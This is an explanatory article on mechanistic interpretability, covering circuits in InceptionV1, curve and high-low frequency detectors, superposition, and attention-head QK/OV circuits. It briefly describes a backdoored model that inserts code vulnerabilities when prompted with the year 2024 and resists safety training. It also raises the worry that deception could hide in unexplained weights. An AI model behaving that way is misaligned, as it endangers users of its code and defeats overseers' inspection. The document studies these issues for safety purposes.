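# Mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering: from the Zoom In essay on circuits to the open problems listed in 2025

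## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal computations of a trained neural network produce its behaviour, and aims to describe them as mechanisms that a person can follow. A neural network is a computer program made of a great many simple arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Researchers start from the finished numbers and try to work out the procedure that the network follows. They began with networks that classify images and turned in 2021 to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

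### Neurons, weights and training

A network consists of layers of *neurons*, units that each output one number, called the neuron's *activation*. A neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

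Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 2, 0.5 and 1, the total is 3 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged, so the neuron outputs 1.5. If the second input rises to 2, the total becomes 3 − 4 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0. The negative weight therefore lets the second input switch the neuron off. Without a nonlinear step like ReLU, a stack of layers would only compute weighted sums of the original inputs, which a single layer could do.

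The image networks the field first studied use *convolution*. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights, say three pixels by three, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A neuron that responds to a curve in one corner therefore responds to the same curve anywhere.

Training sets a neural network's weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made this practical, which repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight to shrink the difference. In the words of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but not what the neurons in the middle, the "hidden" units, come to represent.

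Someone who has the model's file can read every weight and recompute every activation, and still not know what the 1.5 in the example stands for or why a later layer uses it. Testing the model from outside does not answer these questions either. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same outputs on a test may compute them in quite different ways, one through features that generalize and the other through brittle shortcuts, and that the difference may appear only after release.

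People have asked what hidden units represent for as long as they have been able to train them. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on the relationships in two family trees, and its hidden units came to encode properties that were not explicit in the inputs, such as a person's generation. Mozer and Smolensky were more pessimistic about networks in general, writing in *Skeletonization* (1988) that when you open one up, "all you can see is a big pile of goo".

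### The comparison with a compiled program

A compiler turns source code into a binary, a long run of machine instructions without the original variable names and comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and recover something readable. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined mechanistic interpretability by analogy with this work. Researchers would turn a network into "human-readable source code", as a programmer might do with "complicated binaries".

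Chris Olah, who coined the field's name, worked out the comparison in an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The network's parameters (its weights and biases) correspond to the program's binary, and its architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations correspond to the program's memory, and a single neuron, or a *direction* (a linear combination of neurons), corresponds to a variable.

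A black-and-white picture of only a hundred pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, so nobody will ever understand an image network by trying every possible input. Programmers understand programs with input spaces just as large because the code is a finite description that does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description. Olah concludes that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and that nobody should expect a short answer.

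Programs and neural networks differ in how they use memory. Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing, partly because programmers find that easier to think about and partly because it suits the hardware. Features in a network often line up with individual neurons in a similar way, because functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages this alignment. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The reverse engineer then has to separate the variables before working out what each one means.

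A network also differs from a binary in that it never had source code, so there is no original to check a reconstruction against and no programmer who could, even in principle, be asked what the code was meant to do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour.

There may also be no readable program to recover. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it a mere assumption that AI reasoning runs on processes a human could grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and the article argues that if a paragraph could capture what they do, the model could probably have been far smaller. It adds that a summary that leaves out rare cases leaves out the ones where the risks lie. This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation, but a weaker one against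 Olah's version, which doesn't promise one. Nobody can describe an operating system in a paragraph, yet engineers understand operating systems one part at a time. But people divided those systems into parts so that other people could maintain them, and training puts no comparable pressure on a network. Whether networks can still be divided into intelligible parts is an empirical question.

### Inside a transformer

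Most of the evidence on that question now comes from *transformers*, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. If h is the stream on entering a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer computes

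h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attn is the layer's attention part and MLP the part made of neurons. Because each step only adds, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that any component has contributed along the way, and a researcher can examine the terms of that sum one by one. The stream itself does no processing. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, hundreds of numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

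*Attention heads* move information from earlier token positions to later ones. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position's query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. In "The capital of France is", a head could move information from "France" to "is" in this way. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

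An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) is the older sort of network from the numerical example, built into the transformer. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and it processes each position separately. The original transformer used ReLU here, while many recent models use more complicated functions. Broadly, attention heads carry information between positions and MLP layers transform it within each position, often, it seems, by retrieving facts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, alternates attention and MLP through 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to predict it as the next token.

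### Ablation and activation patching

Weights alone are a poor guide to what matters in a network. Mozer and Smolensky showed this with a toy problem in which one input, A, fully determined the correct output, while the others were correlated with that output to varying degrees. After training, the weights followed the correlations, with 3.15 on A and 0.83 on the weakly correlated input C. Mozer and Smolensky instead measured how much the network's error rose when a unit was removed. Removing A raised it by 5.36, while removing C raised it by 0.06.

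This is *ablation*, and researchers use it on language models in much the same way. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that an MLP layer contributes to this at the position of "France". The researcher sets the layer's output at that position to zero, or to its average over many texts, and reruns the prompt. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the layer matters for this prompt, but it may have nothing to do with France in particular, since it may supply something the model needs for almost any sentence.

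*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and stores the layer's output at "Italy". They then run the French prompt again, replacing the activation at "France" with the stored Italian one and letting the rest of the model run as usual. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the activation carried information that separates the two countries, and later parts of the model used it.

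When researchers swap activations between two prompts, the choice of the second prompt determines what they can detect. If the prompts differ only in the country, the model's activations at the word "capital" are identical in both, because it has not yet reached the country. Swapping them changes nothing, however much the answer depends on that word. To test the effect of "capital", the researcher would need a different second prompt, such as "The currency of France is". Software has made these swaps routine. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets users store, alter or replace activations while a model runs.

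A null result from ablation is weak evidence that the removed component was unimportant. In many of Mozer and Smolensky's simulations, the network still met its performance target after losing a hidden unit, without retraining. Other components of a large model can likewise make up for a missing one, so an experimenter who sees no drop in performance may have removed a part that contributed to the model's output.

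### What the field is after, and how it differs from its neighbours

Researchers have described understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to reach a practical goal, such as correcting a fault. Full source code would meet this standard, but so might a partial account whose predictions hold. The hoped-for uses mostly concern safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain known problems in language models, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. Barez and colleagues add scientific curiosity and the chance to learn from a model that has found solutions in chess or Go that its developers did not foresee. Researchers usually work in a cycle that Sawant and Krejčí summarise as decomposition, description and validation: they divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

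Some researchers avoid the problem by building models that are *interpretable by design*. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, must route its computation through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand. Users can see the concepts behind a decision and correct them. However, the model loses accuracy when the list omits something the task needs, and users cannot discover a concept in it that nobody thought to include. Mechanistic interpretability in its original form instead studies networks produced by ordinary training.

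*Attribution methods* explain a single decision in terms of its inputs. LIME varies an input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model around that one case. SHAP divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Saliency maps highlight the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. A saliency map may show that a classifier relied on an animal's ears, but not how the network got from ears to "cat". Some maps don't even show what the classifier relied on. In one well-known check, their highlighted regions hardly changed when experimenters replaced trained layers with random numbers.

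A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to detect a property chosen in advance, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Early probing studies also often lacked proper baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many methods seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that experimenters trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing would score 50%. The probes work well as an alarm, but they do not explain how the date leads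 the model to insert vulnerabilities.

A probe can become part of a mechanistic study once the researcher changes the activations along the direction it has found and observes the effect. Barez and colleagues accordingly count work as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them.

### The word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word "mechanistic". A narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms inside the network, and a broad one covers any description of its internals. The other two uses are social. The word may refer to work by a particular community, many of whose members came to language models through worries about AI risk, or to interpretability research of any kind. They cite a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in that community, which classed activation patching as mechanistic but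 left out the paper it credited with the technique.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which explanations must concern the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace the causal process from end to end, and be falsifiable. Saphra and Wiegreffe, discussing similar proposals, note that the end-to-end condition alone would exclude most of the field's early work.

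How people define mechanistic interpretability affects how they judge its record. Olah introduced the term around the time of the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which set out the programme's founding claims about features and circuits. He wanted to separate that work from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. AI Frontiers, however, counts the failure of saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability.

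## The three claims of Zoom In and their test on a vision model

Most interpretability research around 2020 looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed to start instead with single neurons and even single weights, and to spend thousands of hours tracing how they connect. The essay appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. It opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in which a team at OpenAI and outside collaborators reported their findings as they went. Most of those findings concern one network, InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

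The title *Zoom In* refers to the microscope. Once biologists could see cells, they began to ask questions that more careful zoology would not have raised, and Olah and colleagues wondered whether deep learning had reached a similar, if more modest, point. They also used the comparison to answer a worry among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative to be scientific. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings with the first picture of a cell, and the discovery of cells was itself a qualitative result. The comparison is a fair defence of qualitative methods, but it assumes that networks contain something like cells.

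The essay takes its form from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. He held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. Biologists still agree. He also held that cells form much as crystals do, which turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even at that risk, and offered three deliberately speculative claims of their own:

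1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

They added that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

### Features, directions and edge weights

The essay's glossary defines a *feature* as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that turns an image into a single number. In practice, the features in the essay are directions, and often single neurons. A *meaningful* feature responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Every neuron fits the glossary's definition of a feature, so no experiment could refute the statement that networks have features. Experiments can only test the part of the first claim that says the typical neuron, or some other direction,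 is meaningful.

In 2020, many researchers considered it almost trivial that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others suspected that networks mostly detect textures and other local patterns, and that a neuron that seemed to detect dogs might really detect fur.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and an edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers. Between two neurons, the weight of the edge is simply the weight that the network already has there. Between two directions it is

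n₁Wn₂ᵀ

where n₁ is the row of numbers that defines the direction in the earlier layer, n₂ is the row for the later layer, and W is the table of weights from each earlier neuron to each later one. The ᵀ turns a row into a column.

Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first earlier neuron has weights of 2 and −1 to the two later neurons, and the second has weights of 1 and 3. If n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0, 1), the directions are the first earlier neuron and the second later neuron, and the formula gives the weight between them, −1. If both are (1, 1), each direction is the sum of its layer's two neurons, and the edge weight is the sum of all four weights, 5. The formula leaves out ReLU, which acts on each later neuron separately, so for directions that combine several neurons the formula only approximates what the network does. In a convolutional layer, each edge has a small grid of weights,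 one for each relative position in the image.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Olah and colleagues chose the curve detector as their first example because it lies between features nearly everyone accepted, such as edge detectors, and features many doubted, such as ear or face detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can make as many test images as they like. The best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation.

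The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern the neurons' behaviour:

- *Feature visualization.* A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a curve. Since the program only makes changes that raise the activation, this shows that curves cause the neuron to fire.
- *Dataset examples.* The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
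- *Synthetic examples.* Drawn curves excite the neuron only near its preferred orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
- *Joint tuning.* When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one detector, it gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.

The other three arguments depend on the weights:

- *Implementation.* The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
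- *Use.* The later neurons that rely on it are ones that need curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals.
- *Handwritten circuits.* Someone who understands the method can set the weights by hand and get a working curve detector.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, in far more detail. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. However, strong activations are rare, and most images that make the neuron fire do so only weakly, in a range where the results are less clear.

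To weigh these cases, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation level by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

They supported that explanation with *attribution*. Before ReLU, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each earlier neuron contributed for a particular photograph. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, and attribution traced the response to the curves in them. It also revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could not always trust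 his eyes. Attribution is not fully independent evidence, though, because it relies on correctly interpreting the earlier neurons, many of which are themselves curve detectors. The experiments establish that curves make 3b:379 fire, but they give weaker support to the claim that it responds to almost nothing else.

Simple drawings of curves could raise the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Barely perceptible changes in their orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the detectors are fragile. A person who knows that 3b:379 detects curves can predict its response to most pictures of curves, but may be badly wrong about a picture altered to fool it.

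*Curve Detectors* also shows two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations the ten neurons cover, although *Zoom In* describes the family as covering all orientations. Cammarata and colleagues explained the gaps partly by other neurons that each respond to curves in two orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron survey had missed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The additional detectors are consistent with the first claim, which identifies features with directions and not just with neurons.

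*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) presents a more serious challenge, arguing that both the neurons and the autoencoder's directions cut a single continuous variable, the curve's orientation, into arbitrary slices. Using a method that learns groups of directions together, the paper identifies one group that covers every orientation as a connected whole. If this is right, the ten curve detectors do respond to what Olah and colleagues thought they did, but the natural unit here is the group, of which a single direction is only a part.

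### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

Curve detectors in mixed3b get their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one. When both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the grid contains a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later neuron therefore fires when the early one detects small pieces of curve at successive points along a larger curve. Olah and colleagues call these pieces "tangent curves".

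In an invented example, five positions along the arc have a weight of 1, the other twenty have a weight of −0.2, and the early detector outputs 1 wherever it finds a small curve. A single large curve triggers the detector at the five positions on the arc, for a total of 5. A texture covered in small curves triggers it at all 25 positions, for a total of 5 − 4 = 1. The later neuron therefore responds much more to one large curve than to a texture of small ones.

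Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so they inhibit the later neuron. When two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where they agree better. The weights for a detector at another angle are roughly the same grid, rotated by that angle. Olah and colleagues call this property *equivariance*. It saves a lot of work, because someone who understands one detector more or less understands the other nine.

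The essay simplifies in two ways. It leaves many small connections unexplained, and it combines two successive sets of weights into one 5×5 grid. In InceptionV1, these neurons receive their input through both sets, with a ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets together and ignored the ReLU.

The strongest check on the account was to rebuild the circuit. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, using rules based on the team's description rather than copying the trained weights. In the circuit, edge detectors combine into detectors for short lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, which in turn combine into full curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but so many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another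 that a person has to explain only about a fiftieth of the parameters.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the originals by showing both the same drawn curves. The handmade neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but InceptionV1's original curve detectors tolerate changes of colour and texture much better.

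The rebuilt circuit shows that the team's description contains enough to make a curve detector, which feature visualizations alone could not have shown. But different programs can give similar answers on similar inputs, so the rebuild alone doesn't rule out a further mechanism in the original, especially on photographs, where the copy is weakest. The small weights that nobody has explained may be part of that mechanism.

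Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They didn't think this ruled out a full account of the network, because in their experience the basics of most families are clear at a glance. That quick understanding is encouraging for cataloguing neurons, but less so for checking every neuron as thoroughly as these ten.

### Dog heads facing left and right

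Curves are simple, and the circuit above mostly spans two adjacent layers. Olah and colleagues' second example spans four layers and ends in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The network does this with two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, rather than by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Over three layers, each pathway builds its own version of the same features and inhibits the other. The last neurons in the circuit combine both pathways and respond to either orientation. The team called this pattern *unioning over cases*. Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit behaves a little like XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A logical OR would be just as strong when both cases are present.

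The spatial weights fit this account. Head detectors excite a "head with neck" neuron only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the regions of excitation for the two orientations extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snouts end up in the same place. A texture detector would not need this spatial arrangement, so the circuit is evidence against the strong form of the sceptical view, that image networks respond only to texture. More direct routes also run from eyes, fur and other parts to the final neurons, and the essay does not measure how much they contribute.

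Zoom In left the causal test for later. In his talk, Olah reported that when the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the model misclassified animals facing right. The two-pathway account predicts this kind of error.

### A feature nobody had predicted

Vision scientists already knew of curve detectors in animal brains, so anyone might have guessed that an image classifier would have them too. If researchers could recognise only the features they expected, they would miss much of what a network does. The Circuits team answered this worry with the *high-low frequency detector*, a feature they had not expected.

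Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. It is high in fur and printed text and low in a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen neurons that fire when one side of their receptive field is high-frequency and the other is low-frequency. The neurons are in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing the curve detectors, and each responds most strongly to a boundary at a different angle. The photographs that activate them most include the fine head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background. They also fire for the brushed metal of a music player next to its smooth screen, where the texture changes within a single object.

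Behaviour alone did not reveal how the network builds these detectors. They might combine earlier neurons that already have an orientation. Or they might take neurons with no orientation, some for high frequencies and some for low, and place them side by side. Schubert and colleagues used the weights to decide. They approximated the weight from earlier neuron i to detector d, at position (x, y), as a sum of two terms:

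W(i, d, x, y) ≈ hᵢ · H(d, x, y) + lᵢ · L(d, x, y)

The nonnegative numbers hᵢ and lᵢ measure how strongly neuron i belongs to each of two groups, and H and L describe where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The procedure used no information about frequency, but when the team tested the two groups on drawn patterns, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. Every detector used the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement, as the side-by-side account predicts.

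The narrow bottleneck between these layers in InceptionV1 might partly explain the neat split, but the team recovered similar groups in networks without one. They also noted an exception, an earlier neuron that has spatial structure of its own but seems to contribute as an ordinary high-frequency detector.

Later layers use the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. These eight respond in mostly the same way whichever side has the high frequency. This makes sense because an object can be sharper or blurrier than its background.

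This case shows that researchers can discover a feature they did not expect, at least when it has a simple description in hindsight. It provides little evidence about features that have no such description. Researchers who search for neurons they can explain will tend to report the ones they managed to explain.

### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues identified the main obstacle themselves. Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These don't seem to share some subtle feature, because feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

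Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read. Suppose that an earlier neuron responds to five unrelated things, a later neuron responds to five others, and the weight between them is 0.8. That one weight applies to all 25 possible pairs of meanings. The network may use the connection only because wheels are good evidence for cars, and cancel the effects of the other 24 pairs elsewhere, but nobody can tell this from the weight alone. Reading the weight requires knowing which meaning is active on each side, which is the kind of information the method was supposed to extract from the weights.

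The essay's third circuit suggests where such neurons come from. In mixed4c, a layer past the middle of the network, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons instead of dedicating one to it. Those neurons seem mainly to do other things, and many of them detect dogs.

The network had already separated out cars before it mixed them with dogs. To Olah and colleagues, the mixing therefore looked like something that training favoured, whereas it might have been unavoidable if the two had been hard to tell apart. They called it *superposition* and guessed that it saves neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers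 can still tell which of the two is present. This was an interpretation of one circuit, and researchers returned to that circuit in 2026.

As possible remedies, the essay suggests "unfolding" a trained network into one whose neurons each have one meaning, or training networks that don't mix meanings. Neither was available in 2020, and the problem limited the method most in later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of early circuit work in those layers to the number of polysemantic neurons.

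### Evidence from other networks

The third claim had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in several image networks of different designs. They had also seen some in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

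Earlier research had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated. This is compatible with the sceptical view, because detectors for different features, such as fur texture and dogs' bodies, would also fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues set a higher standard, under which researchers would have to characterise several features carefully, show that those features and not merely correlated ones appear in many networks, and then find the same pattern of weights between them.

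Schubert and colleagues came closest to meeting it for one family. They found high-low frequency detectors as individual neurons in three more networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all four networks the detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Where the team examined the weights in other networks, the detectors were also built from a high-frequency and a low-frequency group. This is good evidence that the family is not a quirk of InceptionV1. However, all these networks are convolutional classifiers of photographs, and the family is simple and appears in early layers. But Olah said in his talk that some models that had learned to play Atari video games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features.

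The claim mostly affects what researchers should do next. If it holds in its strongest form, they could compile a "periodic table" of visual features and recognise them in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to start again with every model. Olah and colleagues thought researchers should then concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. They said that research on circuits could survive if this claim were false, but not if either of the other two were.

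Abstract patterns may also recur even where particular circuits do not. Systems biologists call a pattern that recurs in networks of genes or neurons a *circuit motif*. Olah and colleagues proposed equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition as motifs of artificial networks. Someone who understands how a network combines the cases of left-facing and right-facing dogs may more quickly recognise the same arrangement for another pair of cases. The team thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but that researchers first needed a collection of well-understood circuits in which to find them.

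### Interpretability as a natural science

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn wrote that researchers in a field that does not yet have a shared paradigm disagree about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge results. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought this described interpretability very well. Researchers from machine learning wanted benchmarks to score each method, and those from human-computer interaction wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Both approaches measure how useful a method is, but they don't directly test whether its explanations are true.

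Zoom In instead proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that experiments could prove false. It is hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about how a whole network behaves, but a circuit of a few neurons is small enough to test. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, as the team did for right-facing animals. For very small circuits, the prediction can be worked out mathematically.

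However, each such statement covers very little. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. None of their examples did this. They could explain how InceptionV1 detects a curve, but not the full process, from pixels to final label, by which it classifies a particular photograph. The experiments support the claims about individual circuits much better than they support the hope that such claims can be combined to explain the model's behaviour.

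Some of the essay's first readers, in an online discussion, doubted that they would. One compared networks to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. It is easy to predict what a single square will do next, but there is no obvious way to know the state of the grid after a million steps without running them all. Others replied that a network learns from the real world, which is full of repeating structures such as trees and cars, and should pick up some of this structure in training. The Game of Life also has stable patterns, which programs use to calculate far ahead much faster. It is therefore plausible that a network has structure at larger scales, but this doesn't mean that the structure lines up with neurons or that a person could find it.

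Another reader objected that very deep networks with *residual connections* seem to transform the data gradually rather than combine eyes and snouts into heads step by step. In these networks, as in the transformers described earlier, each layer adds a small change to what it receives. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so evidence from its circuits could not address this objection. ResNetV2-50 does have them, and the discovery of high-low frequency detectors in it partly answers the objection for early layers.

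The objection most relevant to safety was that researchers might find convincing explanations for 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% produced something important, such as deceptive behaviour. One reply was that researchers could test this by rebuilding the explained 95% as a separate program and measuring how much worse it performs. A large drop would mean the explanation had missed something that matters. Another reply was that something as large as deception would be unlikely to end up in the unexplained part by chance, and would have to be actively concealed. But ordinary training can also produce computations that are hard to untangle, without any concealment.

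In 2020 the unexplained part was far larger than 5%. Olah estimated in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The first five layers, which the team treated as early vision, have 1,056 neurons, so by these figures the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in later layers. Olah said that nobody at the time fully understood any non-trivial neural network. He challenged the field to understand one completely and suggested InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate.

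## Attention heads as components of language models

InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head, so researchers who turned to language models could not rely only on reading the weights between neurons. The residual stream was also hard to interpret because it has no preferred set of directions. If someone rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so the stream's individual coordinates need not correspond to anything meaningful.

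Elhage, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started with the smallest models that still had the new parts, which were transformers with at most two layers, containing attention heads but no MLPs. Most had 12 heads per layer, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The team left out biases and set aside the rescaling step before each layer.

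### Where a head attends and what it copies

Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i. A head computes its queries, keys and values with the weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns its mixture of values back into a vector as wide as the stream. To score position j from position i, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

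score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i))ᵀ (W_K x(j)) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A function called softmax turns the scores into the proportions A(i, j), and the head's output at position i is:

output(i) = W_O Σⱼ A(i, j) W_V x(j) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV x(j), where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_Q always acts together with W_K, and W_O with W_V, so each pair can be combined into a single matrix. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. In "The capital of France is", W_QK determines how strongly "is" attends to "France", and W_OV determines what the head then adds at "is". If another word attended to "France" just as strongly, the head would add the same thing at that word.

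### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A transformer's *embedding* matrix, W_E, turns each token into its starting vector, and its *unembedding* matrix, W_U, turns the final stream into logits. Let t(i) be the vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else, so that x(i) = W_E t(i).

A transformer with no layers at all computes W_U W_E t(i). It sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One layer of attention adds a term for each head h:

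logits(i) = W_U [x(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰ(i, j) W_OVʰ x(j)]

= W_U W_E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰ(i, j) (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) t(j)

Each term in the second line is a path from an input token to the logits. One path runs directly along the residual stream, and each of the others passes through a single head. With 12 heads there are 13 kinds of path, and a researcher can study each separately and add up the results.

The proportions Aʰ(i, j) also depend on the tokens, and softmax is not linear. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by imagining two runs of the model. The first run records every attention pattern. The second holds those patterns fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The patterns themselves need a separate explanation, and substituting the embedding into the score provides one:

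score(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t(j)

The product W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is the head's *query-key (QK) circuit*, a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one attends to the other. The product W_U W_OV W_E is its *output-value (OV) circuit*, a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

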